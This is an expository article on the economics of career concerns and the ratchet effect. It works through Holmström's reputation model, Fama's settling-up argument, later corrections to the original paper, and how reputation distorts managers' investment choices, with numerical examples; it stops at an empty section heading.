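# Career Concerns and the Ratchet Effect: How Learning About Ability Strengthens or Weakens Incentives for Effort

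## Hidden effort, unknown ability and learning from results

Career concerns and the ratchet effect are two ways that learning about a person's ability changes how hard that person works. A career concern arises when employers infer from good results that a worker is able and pay them more in future, which gives the worker a reason to put in extra effort now. The ratchet effect arises when whoever sets the terms of the work infers from good results that more is possible and makes the terms harder, which gives the worker a reason to hold back. Economists have used career concerns to explain why managers on a fixed salary work hard, and the ratchet effect to explain why Soviet factories and piece-rate workers produced less than they could.

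### Hidden effort and the price of risk

The theory starts with a principal who wants work done and an agent who does it. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the examples of manager and employee, client and lawyer, patient and doctor, and a company's board and its chief executive. "Effort" means anything the principal values and the agent finds burdensome, which need not be physical work or long hours.

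Most principals cannot both see an agent's effort and prove it in court, so they cannot pay for the right amount of it. A board, for example, sees the share price and the accounts but not exactly how the chief executive runs the firm. The agent may then do what suits him at the expense of the two parties' joint gain, which economists call moral hazard.

The usual remedy is to pay for results, which does improve them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to that year's economics prize, cites Edward Lazear's study of a car-glass company that switched from fixed pay to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of the rise came from the average worker producing more, and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there. In Bruce Shearer's field experiment at a tree-planting firm, the same switch raised output by more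 than 20 percent.

Results also depend on luck, so tying pay to results makes the agent's income uncertain. An agent who did not mind risk could pay the principal a fixed fee and keep everything he produced. He would then weigh the burden of his effort against its full benefit. But most people dislike risk, and the principal has to compensate them for bearing it.

In a simple model, an agent's output is y = e + ε, where e is effort and ε is random noise that averages zero. Effort costs the agent c(e), and its marginal cost is c′(e). Each extra unit of effort adds one unit of output, so effort is efficient where c′(e) = 1. Beyond that point, another unit costs the agent more than it produces. If c(e) = e²/40, then c′(e) = e/20 and efficient effort is 20.

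Now let the principal pay a fixed salary plus a bonus of α for each unit of output. The agent works until c′(e) = α, so a bonus rate below one brings less than efficient effort. But a higher rate also exposes him to more luck, at a cost of ½rα²σ², where r measures his dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of luck, a measure of how widely it scatters. The best rate balances the two:

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

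Here c″ is the rate at which c′ rises, which is 1/20 in the example. If the variance of luck is 100 and r is 0.2, the best bonus rate is one half and the agent's effort is 10. The joint gain is 5, compared with 10 if effort were visible. Half of the loss comes from lower effort and half from the risk.

Evidence for this trade-off is more mixed than the evidence that people respond to pay. Some studies of chief executives find weaker incentives where results are harder to measure, while others find no relation or the opposite one. One likely reason is that people who tolerate risk choose risky jobs and accept strong incentives. Ackerberg and Botticini studied farm contracts in Renaissance Italy and found that less risk-averse tenants preferred riskier crops. Once they accounted for this preference, the contracts fitted the theory.

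### Estimating ability from output

Most employees, Holmström notes, are on fixed pay. In the model above such people would do no more than the minimum, because nothing they produce affects what they receive. The picture changes once agents differ in lasting ability and nobody knows exactly who is able. Write θ for ability, and output becomes:

y = θ + e + ε

Efficient effort is still where c′(e) = 1. Ability does not enter that condition, so more and less able agents should work equally hard here, though the more able ones produce more. Economists have used this equation for four decades. Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, builds on it and calls the two-period version the workhorse of the field.

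Observers see only y and want to know θ. They first subtract the effort they expect, e*, which they can work out if they know how much the agent dislikes effort and what he stands to gain from it. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, calls the remainder a "de-biased signal", since it contains only ability and luck. Observers then subtract average ability, μ, to find the surprise, and must judge how much of it to attribute to ability.

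When ability and luck are independent and both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, Bayes' rule (the rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence) gives an exact answer. The share due to ability is the signal weight:

τ = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

The new estimate of ability is μ + τ(y − e* − μ). When people differ greatly in ability and luck matters little, τ is close to one and a good result is strong evidence of high ability. As luck accounts for more of the variation in results, τ falls toward zero and observers revise their estimate less.

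Suppose average ability is 50, observers expect effort of 10, and ability and luck each have a variance of 100. Then τ = 0.5 and expected output is 60. If an agent produces 70, observers attribute half of the extra 10 to ability and raise their estimate from 50 to 55. If the variance of luck were 300 instead, τ would be 0.25 and the estimate would rise only to 52.5.

Each result also makes observers more certain about ability, so later results get less weight if ability stays fixed. In the example, the variance of their belief about ability falls from 100 to 50. The next result therefore gets a weight of 50/150, or one third, and another surprise of 10 would move the estimate by only 3.3.

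Adding effort to ability, rather than multiplying the two, simplifies the model by making a result equally informative about ability however hard the agent worked. Gan and Li (2025), in *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns*, describe a case where this fails. A project either succeeds or fails. Without effort, everyone has the same chance of success, but effort raises that chance more for abler agents. If observers expect no effort, success tells them nothing about ability, so the agent has no reputation to gain by working. If they expect effort, success is a sign of ability, so the agent has a reason to work. Either expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling. The additive equation rules out such cases, so its predictions are more clear-cut than they would be for some real jobs.

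### Why the agent tries to mislead and fails

Because observers cannot see effort, they cannot tell an extra unit of it from ability or luck. A unit of effort beyond what they expect raises output by one and their estimate of ability by τ. If an agent chooses e when observers expect e*, they estimate the agent's ability at μ + τ(e − e*) on average. In the example, effort of 14 instead of 10 would raise the average estimate from 50 to 52.

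Observers know about this temptation, though, and can calculate how much effort it will produce. Suppose that each unit of estimated ability raises the agent's later pay by one unit, and that he values later pay as much as present pay. One more unit of effort then earns him 0.5 and costs him e/20, so he stops at e = 10. Observers expected this effort and have already subtracted it from his results, so their estimate of his ability is right on average and his effort has not improved his reputation.

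If the agent reduces his effort to 6, observers still subtract 10 from his results, and their average estimate of his ability falls to 48. He keeps working to avoid looking worse than he is. Economists call this an equilibrium because the agent's effort is his best choice given what observers expect, and they expect the effort he chooses. His effort doesn't mislead observers, because they expect it, but luck can still make an agent of average talent look talented for a while.

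The argument assumes that observers start with correct beliefs about the agent. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) keeps the additive output equation but allows a belief about the agent's mean ability to be both certain and wrong. Someone with such a belief cannot revise it, so they must attribute every surprising result to something else, such as the productivity of effort. The result that nobody is fooled therefore depends on people sharing correct beliefs about the probabilities, and it is weakest where observers have little experience with the kind of agent they are judging.

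### Contracts, promises and who knows what

In the example, two different incentives each led to effort of 10. The first was an explicit incentive, a bonus of one half written into a contract. The second was an implicit incentive, the effect of today's output on later pay that no present contract fixes. An agent on a fixed salary has no explicit incentive but may have a strong implicit one. Many workers see their jobs as part of a career. In a 2024 Pew survey that Yildirim cites, half of employed American adults called their job a career and another 15 percent called it a stepping stone to one.

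An implicit incentive works only if the agent believes the later reward or penalty will come. Competition between employers can make a reward believable. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that if other employers also see the good result, they will bid for the agent, and the current employer will have to pay more even if no one promised it.

Where competition does not settle later terms, incentives depend heavily on whether the principal can commit now to the terms she will apply later, whatever she learns in between. Without commitment, the parties have only short-term contracts, and the principal uses past results to set each new one. *The Curse of Long Horizons* (Bhaskar and Mailath, 2018) takes an example from Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. A firm installs new equipment, and neither the firm nor its workers know how much a worker should be able to produce with it. As the firm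 observes output, it makes sense to adjust the standard. Workers who foresee the adjustment have less reason to produce much in the meantime.

A principal with full commitment could promise not to change the standard. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, show that a regulator with this power would offer a firm the same scheme in both periods, without using what it learned in the first. They explain that such promises are rare because one government cannot bind the next, and private parties find it expensive to write contracts that cover tasks and technologies they cannot yet describe.

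What the agent knows at the start also matters. Under symmetric uncertainty, the agent and principal are equally unsure of the agent's ability or the difficulty of the job, and both learn from output. Under hidden information, the agent already knows these things. Holmström's account of career concerns assumes symmetric uncertainty, which Yildirim points out is convenient because agents who do not know their own talent cannot be trying to signal it. Work on the ratchet effect has more often assumed hidden information, as Laffont and Tirole do with a firm that knows its own efficiency.

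The distinction between the two is not sharp, because an agent can create private knowledge by departing from the effort expected of him. Take again the agent who secretly relaxes from 10 to 6, and suppose that ability and luck together come out average, so that output is 56. The principal subtracts the 10 she expected, gets 46, and lowers her estimate of his ability from 50 to 48. The agent subtracts 6 and keeps his estimate at 50. Bhaskar and Mailath's ratchet effect arises from this kind of gap. In their equilibrium the two parties' beliefs agree, but an agent who shirks knows afterwards that the job is easier than the principal thinks, and he can profit from the terms she sets for a harder job.

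Looking more able can help an agent or hurt him. Consider the agent whose output of 70 raised his estimated ability from 50 to 55. If several employers compete for him, his pay rises by 5. If a single principal decides what he must deliver for the same pay, she can raise the requirement by 5. The estimate is updated in the same way in both cases, but an extra unit of effort today brings half a unit more pay in the first and half a unit more work in the second. Laffont and Tirole noted in a footnote that Holmström's agent tries to prove that he is efficient, while theirs may try to prove the opposite. They named three differences between the models. Holmström's agent does not know his own ability, his contract cannot depend on his output, and he faces a competitive market that pays for past performance. They left open which of these differences reverses the incentive.

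## A manager paid only through reputation: Holmström's model

When employers compete for managers, a better reputation brings better pay. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that this can be enough to make managers do their jobs properly without an incentive contract. The argument concerned large companies with thousands of small shareholders, who spread their money over many firms to limit risk, so few have much reason to watch any one firm. Its managers could in principle shirk or spend the firm's money on their own comfort at the shareholders' expense.

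Fama answered that managers rent out their skills at a rate that depends on their record. A manager who lets the firm down may lose nothing this year, but he will earn less later, from this employer or another. Fama called this "ex post settling up". If the present value of the manager's lost future pay is at least as large as the harm he did to the shareholders, he gains nothing by shirking. Managers also watch one another, because outsiders judge all of them by the firm's results, and an ambitious subordinate can gain by overtaking a lazy superior.

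Settling up is complete under three conditions. Managers' talents and their taste for shirking must be uncertain and changeable, so that employers have to keep inferring them from results. Employers must draw those inferences sensibly. The resulting changes in pay must outweigh the gain from shirking. Fama conceded that the last condition, stated so generally, assumes the answer, and he gave examples. The quality of an article may matter more to a young economist's future earnings than to its publisher, in which case reputation gives the economist more than the full return on the work. A manager close to retirement gets less than the full return, because employers have few years of pay left to revise. Fama did not claim that settling up is always complete, and left its strength as a question for evidence.

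The argument lacked a model of how the manager chooses effort. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, supplied one and found that Fama's conclusion holds only under narrow assumptions. Holmström wrote the paper in 1982 for a volume in honour of the rector of a Helsinki business school, and published it in 1999 with only technical corrections. Part of it concerns managers who choose investments, but economists know it best for its model of effort.

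### A career of two years

The manager in Holmström's model receives his salary at the start of each year, so it cannot depend on that year's output. He does not mind risk. He and the employers hold the same beliefs about his ability and all see his output. Because employers compete for him, his salary equals the output they expect, which is their estimate of his ability plus the effort they think he will make.

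If everyone already knew his ability, he would make no effort even in a long career, because nothing he produced could change anyone's mind.

With two years, the solution starts from the end. In year 2 no later pay is at stake, so he makes no effort, employers expect none, and his salary is simply their estimate of his ability. In year 1 an extra unit of effort raises that estimate by the signal weight τ, on average. A unit of pay next year is worth δ to him today, so he works until

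c′(e₁) = δτ

If the manager values next year's pay as highly as this year's, δ is one and the condition becomes c′(e₁) = τ. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) show in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* that this equilibrium is the only one when the marginal cost of effort keeps rising. The same condition gives the effort of 10 in the earlier example, where 20 would have been efficient. Since τ is always below one, a manager with only one year of later pay works less than is efficient.

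The manager's effort also depends on what else employers know. Liang poses two variations as exercises, worked here with the numbers from the running example. Suppose employers also have a test of the manager's ability that is as accurate as a year's output. With two pieces of evidence besides their initial estimate, they reduce the weight on output from one half to one third, and effort falls from 10 to about 6.7. Suppose instead that the extra evidence concerns luck, such as whether he had help or a run of bad days. If it halves the variance of the luck that employers cannot account for, the weight on output rises from one half to two thirds, and effort rises from 10 to about 13.3. Better information about the manager's ability therefore weakens his career concern, because employers learn less from his output, while better information about his circumstances strengthens it.

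### A long career with fixed ability

In a longer career, one good result affects pay for many years. We can track this with μₜ, the weight that employers keep on their old estimate when they see the output of year t. (The previous section used μ for average ability, but here it always means this weight.) The new evidence gets the remaining weight, 1 − μₜ, which equals τ in year 1.

Consider one extra unit of effort in year t. It adds one unit to output, which raises the estimate at the start of year t+1 by 1 − μₜ. During year t+1 a new result comes in, and employers keep only the fraction μₜ₊₁ of what they believed before. By the start of year t+2, the remaining effect is (1 − μₜ)μₜ₊₁. Every further year multiplies it by another weight. Pay rises one for one with the estimate, so the manager adds up these effects, discounts each by the years he has to wait for it, and works until the marginal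 cost of effort equals the total:

c′(eₜ) = (1 − μₜ)(δ + δ²μₜ₊₁ + δ³μₜ₊₁μₜ₊₂ + …)

The compact form of the same condition is

c′(eₜ) = (1 − μₜ) Σ_{s≥t+1} δ^{s−t} Π_{i=t+1}^{s−1} μᵢ

Here s is the year in which the extra pay arrives, Σ adds over all such years, and Π multiplies the weights of the years in between. For pay in the next year, there are no years in between, so the product is one.

If ability never changes and its initial variance equals the variance of luck, the employers' estimate is a plain average of their initial estimate and every result so far. An extra unit of output in year 1 therefore raises pay by half a unit in year 2, a third in year 3 and a quarter in year 4. With δ = 0.9, these increases in pay are worth 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18 in year 1, and the increases over all future years add up to about 1.56.

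In year 1 the return is 1.56, above the efficient level of one, so the manager works too hard. With an effort cost of e²/40, he makes about 31 units of effort instead of 20. The return drops to 0.90 by year 4. In year 10 a new result is only one of eleven pieces of evidence, so the return is about 0.53 and he makes between 10 and 11 units. By year 30 the return is about 0.23, and it keeps falling towards zero. His effort declines because his record becomes too long for one more year to change it much. Retirement plays no part, since the manager in the model never retires.

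Holmström compared the early years to a rat race. As in the two-year case, employers subtract the effort they expect, so the 31 units gain him no reputation, but making only 20 would lower their estimate of his ability by between 5 and 6 units on average. He and the employers could not settle on 20 either, because if employers expected 20, an extra unit would cost him about 1 and add 1.56 to his later pay. He would do more, and employers would come to expect more, until he reached 31, where an extra unit costs him as much as it adds to his later pay.

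His salary covers the effort that employers expect, so he is paid for the extra hours. But the last 11 units of effort produce output worth 11 and cost him about 14. The joint gain from his effort that year is about 6.9, compared with 10 at the efficient level.

In this model the manager's effort depends on how long he has worked, not on how well he has done. With normal distributions, each result makes employers more certain by a fixed amount, whether the result is good or bad. Two managers in their tenth year therefore work equally hard, even if one has had a string of successes and the other a string of failures. The same property resolves a complication from the previous section, that a manager who has secretly slackened knows more about his ability than employers do. This knowledge does not change what a further unit of effort will bring him, so it does not change what he does next.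 Dewatripont and colleagues explain that with other production functions and distributions, the manager learns privately how productive his effort is and has to consider what each choice of effort will teach him. They therefore limited their own general analysis to two periods.

As evidence that people slow down with experience, Holmström cited a study by Medoff and Abraham, who measured the productivity of different age groups within job categories and found signs that younger people produced more. He called the evidence less than overwhelming. The finding is evidence about effort only if people in the same category are about equally able, which is uncertain because older people who remain in a junior grade may be the ones their employers passed over for promotion.

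### What the original paper got wrong

The effort condition above comes from Heinsalu's (2018) *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*. The original paper gave two different formulas for it, each with an index error.

For fixed ability, Holmström started the sum in year t instead of year t+1. This counts a rise in the current year's salary, which the employer has already paid. In the example, the return in year 1 would be 2.56 instead of 1.56. His formula for changing ability started the sum in the right year but multiplied by one weight too many, as if every gain in reputation had faded for an extra year before it reached the manager's pay. In the same example, the return would be 1.23.

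Heinsalu found that the main results survive these corrections but need stronger assumptions about the cost of effort than the original paper stated. Effort falls to zero only if even the smallest amount is a burden. If a manager enjoys his work enough that the first few units of effort are no burden, his effort falls to that level and stays there.

### When ability keeps changing

When ability is fixed, reputation motivates a manager less over a long career because employers eventually learn how able he is. Holmström removed this feature by letting ability change each year by a random amount that averages zero, as a manager's skills improve or go out of date. Recent results are then better evidence of his current ability than old ones, and employers never finish learning about it.

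Let N be the variance of luck and V the variance of employers' beliefs about ability just before they see a result. The weight on the old estimate is μ = N/(V + N). Seeing the result reduces the variance of their beliefs from V to μV. The year's change in ability then adds new uncertainty of vN, where v is the variance of the ability shocks divided by the variance of luck. In a steady state the loss and the gain cancel:

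V = μV + vN

Since V/N equals (1 − μ)/μ, this becomes (1 − μ)²/μ = v, or

μ + 1/μ = 2 + v

If v is 0.5, μ is 0.5 and employers give half of the weight to the latest result. If v is 0.05, which means ability changes slowly compared with luck, μ is 0.8 and the latest result gets only a fifth of the weight.

Once μ is constant, the return to effort is easy to add up. An extra unit raises pay by 1 − μ next year, by (1 − μ)μ the year after, by (1 − μ)μ² the year after that, and so on. Discounting and summing gives

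c′(e) = δ(1 − μ)/(1 − δμ)

With δ = 0.9, the return is 0.82 when v is 0.5 and 0.64 when v is 0.05. In the running example, the manager exerts about 16 units of effort a year in the first case and 13 in the second, throughout his career. Holmström shows in his first proposition that steady effort never exceeds the efficient level, and that it comes closer to that level when the manager is more patient, when ability changes more, and when luck matters less. When ability changes more or luck matters less, employers respond faster to a new result, so the manager is rewarded sooner and loses less of the reward to discounting.

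The table compares the return to a unit of effort in three careers. All three begin with equal variances of ability and luck, and δ is 0.9 throughout. The efficient return is 1.

| Year | Fixed ability | Slow drift (v = 0.05) | Fast drift (v = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.26 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
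| Long run | 0 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Drift lowers the return at the start of a career, because an early success goes out of date sooner, and raises it later, because employers still have something to learn. Under Holmström's second proposition, if employers begin less certain about a manager than they will be in the steady state, as is usual for a young one, his effort starts high and falls steadily toward its long-run level. If they begin more certain, it rises. With fast drift, the starting uncertainty happens to equal the steady level, so effort never changes. A step in the original proof fails under either reading of its notation, but Heinsalu gives two ways to repair it.

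### In what sense Fama was right

Without discounting, one unit of effort in the steady state brings the manager wage gains of 1 − μ, (1 − μ)μ, (1 − μ)μ² and so on in successive periods. These gains add up to one, whatever the value of μ. The manager eventually gets back everything he adds to output, so he has the right incentive to work.

Fama had already made this calculation. His most precise example assumed that a manager's expected output changes randomly from year to year, that measured output also reflects luck, and that interest rates are zero. Each year's measured output then enters later salaries with weights that total one. He observed that employers in effect pay the manager his own output, spread over later years. Luck affects how long this takes but not the total he receives. He added that the manager is paid in full only by coincidence, since employers choose the weights solely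 to forecast his output as well as they can.

With discounting, Fama's result holds in the limit, since for any given amount of drift the steady return δ(1 − μ)/(1 − δμ) approaches one as δ approaches one. At δ = 0.99, the return is 0.98 with fast drift and 0.95 with slow drift. The less ability drifts, the more patient the manager must be for the return to come near one. If v is 0.001, the return is 0.22 at δ = 0.9, about 0.75 at δ = 0.99 and 0.97 at δ = 0.999.

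Patience has a different effect when ability is fixed. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the return in year 1 from 1.56 to 3.65 and in year 10 from 0.53 to 1.96. With δ at 0.99, the return stays above one for about forty years. A patient manager therefore overworks for most of his career, because every early result remains permanently in the average that determines his pay.

Holmström then set δ equal to one. He found it striking that any drift in ability seemed to make long-run effort efficient, when effort with fixed ability would fall to zero. Heinsalu shows that this comparison is not well defined. Without discounting, an endless career brings infinite total pay under almost any plan, so no plan is better than another. With drift, the condition for effort still has a sensible solution, c′(e) = 1, which can be used to define the manager's choice. With fixed ability, the gains from a unit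 of effort in year 1 are 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which add up to infinity rather than zero, so no finite effort satisfies the condition. If employers expected infinite effort, they would also expect infinite output, and they could not use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about a manager who produced anything less.

### Time and risk

Fama acknowledged that the end of a career limits how far later wages can settle up for a manager's output. If a manager has T years of pay left after this one, he gets back only 1 − μᵀ of an extra unit of output in the steady state, even without discounting. With five years left, that is 97 percent if ability drifts fast enough to make μ equal to 0.5, but only 67 percent if μ is 0.8. In his last year, he gets back nothing. Reputation therefore gives the weakest incentive to older managers in jobs where luck makes their contribution hard to see.

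Young managers work too hard, even if they don't discount the future. In that case, when ability drifts slowly, the return to effort falls from 1.86 in year 1 to 1.12 in year 5 and 1.01 in year 10, approaching the efficient value of 1. Effort becomes efficient only after employers' uncertainty settles at its long-run level, which takes longest when luck is large compared with the changes in ability. Holmström concluded that even if the steady state were efficient, a good deal of inefficiency could remain before then.

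Pay that follows reputation is also risky. The manager in the model does not mind risk, but most people do. In the running example, the salary in year 2 has a standard deviation of about 7 around an average ability of 50, and half of its variance comes from luck in year 1. Holmström saw this risk as the most obvious reason why contracts would still matter, since the labour market does not insure the manager against it. An employer cannot easily do so by promising a constant salary either, because rivals will bid away any manager who turns out to be able.

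Fama's partial reply was that a manager could accept pay equal to his measured output each year and use savings and loans to even out the good and bad years. Over a long career this would remove much of the effect of luck, but it would not protect him if he turned out to be less able than everyone had hoped, which would lower his pay for as long as the lower ability lasted. Fama recognised that a risk-averse manager might therefore want a long-term contract, but assumed that such contracts were often too costly to write. They would be especially costly for corporations in fast-changing industries. Governments and universities can forecast their needs better, so they could offer long contracts and attract the more cautious professionals.

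### When ability and effort do not simply add

Even when managers are patient and do not mind risk, the efficient result depends on output being the sum of ability, effort and luck (y = θ + e + ε). Holmström showed this with examples that leave out luck, so that all the reward for a year's effort comes in the following year's pay. Effort in these examples would be efficient every year if the equation were additive and there were no discounting.

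In one example, output is f(θ) + e, so each unit of effort still adds one unit of output, but ability contributes through a curve. Suppose the curve is exponential, so that each further unit of ability adds more output than the one before. When employers see higher output, they infer higher ability and then forecast next year's output, allowing for another random change in ability. From the higher starting point, an upward change adds more output than an equal downward change takes away. The expected reward for a unit of effort is therefore more than one, and the manager works too hard. If yearly changes in ability have a variance of 0.25, the reward is about 1.13. For curves that bend strongly the other way, the reward can be less than one, and he works too little.

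In another example, output is the product of ability and effort, y = θe, and effort costs e²/2. A unit of effort now produces θ, so efficient effort equals ability, and abler managers should work harder. A better reputation also raises pay by more, because employers expect both more ability and more effort from a manager they think able. Holmström stated that managers would work too hard when employers think them able and too little when employers think them weak, so effort would vary more than it should.

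The claim about able managers is easy to confirm. Suppose expected ability is 10 and the yearly shock to ability has a variance of 4. At the efficient effort of 10, another unit of effort raises output by 10, but it raises the manager's later pay by 10.4, net of the extra effort his better reputation will require. The claim about weak managers looks doubtful. If m is expected ability and s² is the variance of the shock, Holmström compared a return of m² + s² with an efficient return of m, and the first can be smaller when m is below one. But employers have to divide output by expected effort to work out ability, which makes the return m + s²/m. This is greater than m whenever m is positive.

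Multiplying ability by effort can also make employers' expectations self-fulfilling, as in the earlier example of a project that succeeds or fails. Gan and Li observe that most work on career concerns avoids this problem by keeping the additive equation. *Career concerns with exponential learning* (2017) is an exception. In its model, effort raises the chance that a skilled agent makes a single breakthrough but does not help unskilled agents, so a lack of success counts against an agent more heavily when employers believe he has been working hard.

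Additivity can also fail because of how firms assign people to jobs, even if output is additive within each job. Suppose a junior post yields θ + e and a senior post yields 2θ − 60 + e. Ability counts twice as much in the senior post, and a firm does best to promote people whose estimated ability is above 60. For a junior manager close to that threshold, an extra unit of effort adds one unit to output now, but it looks to firms like an extra unit of ability, which is worth two units of pay above the threshold. He can therefore earn close to twice what his extra effort produces. Holmström compared him to students who work hard for grades in a subject that will never make them more productive. The effort benefits them by moving them into better positions, even if it is wasted from society's point of view.

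Holmström expected that if employers could add bonuses to the incentives from reputation, managers would still need the least extra encouragement early in their careers and in jobs where pay rises more and more steeply with ability.

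## A manager choosing investments under a career concern

A career concern gives a manager a reason to work, as the firm wants, but it can also lead him to choose investments against the firm's interest. Holmström and Ricart i Costa (1986), in *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management*, called reputation "the source rather than the resolution of incentive problems".

Firms often complain that their managers, especially the younger ones, are too cautious. Holmström thought that existing theory explained this poorly. In earlier models, managers and owners disagreed about risk only because the firm made the manager bear some of it. A large company doesn't need to do that, because it can pay the manager a constant salary and ask him to choose what is best for the shareholders, and he loses nothing by agreeing. Holmström argued that competition for managers rules out a constant salary, so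 an investment that reveals a manager's talent puts his pay at risk.

### Projects that test talent

In Holmström's first example, a manager is either talented or not, and neither he nor anyone else knows which. His reputation is the probability that he is talented. Suppose it starts at 1/2, and he finds a project that succeeds with probability 0.8 if he is talented and 0.4 if he isn't. Its overall chance of success is 0.6. By Bayes' rule, a success raises his reputation to 2/3 and a failure lowers it to 1/4. Before he knows the result, his expected reputation is

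0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 1/2

He would have the same reputation if he did nothing. This is true for any numbers. Let π be his initial reputation, s the chance of success if he is talented, and p the overall chance of success. A success moves his reputation to πs/p and a failure moves it to π(1 − s)/(1 − p), so the average is

p × πs/p + (1 − p) × π(1 − s)/(1 − p) = πs + π(1 − s) = π

If employers could expect the result to improve their opinion of him, they would already think better of him.

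Now suppose his later pay is 100 times his reputation. Without the project he will earn 50. With it he will earn either 67 or 25, which is 50 on average. A manager who doesn't mind risk is indifferent, so we can expect him to propose whatever the firm would like best. A manager who dislikes risk prefers the certain 50, however profitable the project would be for the firm. In this example the manager can prove to his superiors what a project is like once he proposes it, but they can't see the projects he leaves out. If he says he found nothing worth doing, they can't show that he is wrong.

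The manager also ranks risky projects differently from the firm. Consider a second project that succeeds for certain if he is talented and with probability 0.2 if he isn't. Its overall chance of success is again 0.6, so if it pays the same amounts as the first, the firm values them equally. But its outcome reveals much more about his talent, so he will earn 83 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. He would rather have a project that can easily fail for reasons unrelated to his talent. The firm has no reason to share this preference, and might even prefer the second project if it needs to know whom to promote.

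The firm could try to align the manager's interests with its own by giving him a stake in the result. Holmström suggested that a stock option might work better than shares, because an option gains value when the firm does well but does not add to the manager's losses when it does badly. He left the idea for later researchers to check.

### When only the manager can judge the project

In the second example, the manager doesn't mind risk, but he alone knows how promising the project is. The project either gains 1 or loses 1. If he is untalented, each result is equally likely. If he is talented, it succeeds with probability s. He observes s, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, before deciding whether to invest. The project's promise is z = 2s − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. Since he is talented with probability 1/2, the project's expected profit is z/2, and the firm wants him to invest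 whenever z is above zero.

The manager's career lasts two periods. In the second, no later pay depends on his reputation, so he invests whenever the firm would want him to. His expected value to an employer is then a quarter of his reputation, and competition among employers sets his pay at that amount. In the first period he therefore wants to maximize his expected reputation.

Suppose employers expect him to invest whenever z is above zero. They see whether he invests and whether the project succeeds, but not z. The projects he accepts would have an average z of 0.5, so a talented manager would succeed with probability 0.75 and an untalented one with probability 0.5. A success therefore raises his reputation to 0.6, and a failure lowers it to 1/3. If he doesn't invest, it stays at 1/2, because talent has no effect on how promising a project he is offered.

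Since the manager doesn't know whether he is talented, he puts his own chance of success at 1/2 + z/4. If z is barely above zero, investing gives him an expected reputation of about 0.47, so he declines a project that the firm would want. He breaks even at z = 0.5, where his chance of success is 0.625:

0.625 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 1/3 = 0.5

The manager will invest only if z is above 0.5. Employers can work this out, and if they expect that cutoff, they assume that accepted projects have an average z of 0.75. They then judge a failure more severely, because a talented manager should rarely fail with such projects. His reputation after a failure drops to 0.2, so he needs a z of 0.75 to break even. If employers expect a cutoff of 0.75, he needs a z of 0.875.

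| Cutoff employers expect | Reputation after success | Reputation after failure | Manager's actual cutoff | Share of possible profit the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 44% |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.875 | 23% |
| 0.875 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.9375 | 12% |

The cutoff moves halfway to one each time because employers judge every accepted project as if it had average promise. A manager with an average project expects to keep his reputation, but one with a less promising project expects to lose some of his, so he drops out. This raises the average, and managers whose projects now fall below it drop out too. The cutoff employers expect equals the cutoff managers use only when both are one, and then nobody invests. Holmström compared this to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers offer a price for average quality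 and owners of better cars withdraw until there may be no market left.

Investment collapses completely only because the manager has nothing at stake but his reputation. If he also had a 5 percent share of the project's profit or loss, the expected and actual cutoffs would both be about 0.32, and the firm would keep about 90 percent of the possible profit. The example is better evidence that career concerns make managers cautious than that they can stop investment altogether.

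### Insuring the manager and rationing capital

Holmström and Ricart i Costa found that when a manager dislikes this risk to his reputation, the firm's best contract guarantees him a minimum level of pay and gives him more if his market value rises above it. His pay is then an option on the value of his human capital, meaning what his skills are worth to employers.

In the first example, suppose the firm guarantees the manager at least 45 later on and covers the cost by paying him less than he is worth at the start. If he does nothing, his market value remains 50. If he takes the first project, he will get 67 after a success and 45 after a failure, for an average of 58. The harsher test gives him 83 or 45, for an average of 68. Unless he strongly dislikes risk, he now wants to invest, and he prefers projects that would reveal more about him.

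The insurance therefore stops the manager from investing too little, but by protecting him from failure it gives him a reason to invest even when the firm expects to lose money. Holmström and Ricart i Costa propose rationing capital, with superiors limiting how much he may invest. They show that rationing does better than setting an internal price for capital and letting managers decide how much to use. Holmström had already suspected that career concerns might help explain why firms have such detailed and centralised procedures for approving investments.

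### When managers want the test

Besides a guarantee, Holmström conceded two other ways to make a manager welcome risk. One is that pay may be convex in talent, meaning that it rises faster at higher levels of talent. Suppose employers pay 40 to anyone whose reputation is 1/2 or lower, and 2 more for each percentage point above that. The manager in the first example gets 40 if he does nothing. If he takes the project, he gets 73 after a success and 40 after a failure. That averages 60, so even a fairly cautious manager might take the project.

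A manager may also know more about his own talent than employers do. A manager who knows he is talented gives the same project an 80 percent chance of success, so he expects investing to raise his reputation from 0.50 to 0.58, while one who knows he is untalented expects his reputation to fall to 0.42. If employers understand this, they will take investing as a sign of talent, and untalented managers will be tempted to invest too.

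Private knowledge can also make managers too cautious. In Caruana and Celentani's (2002) *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation*, only a good manager can foresee whether a project will succeed. Without that foresight, the project is worth taking. If managers act in the firm's interest, a good one turns down the projects he knows will fail, while a bad one takes every project and sometimes fails. A bad manager is therefore tempted to turn projects down to pass for a good one. To stop him, the firm may have to pay generously after a failure. Caruana and Celentani suggest that this could explain "golden parachutes", the large payments that some executives receive when they lose their jobs.

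They find that such contracts only partly correct the problem. Managers who start with a poor reputation invest too much, those with a middling reputation invest too little, and those with a good one invest efficiently. This result depends on contracts being short-term. If the two sides could bind themselves at the start of the manager's career, they could remove his reason to distort investment. But once they learn how good he is, one of them will want to break the contract.

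### Copying other managers

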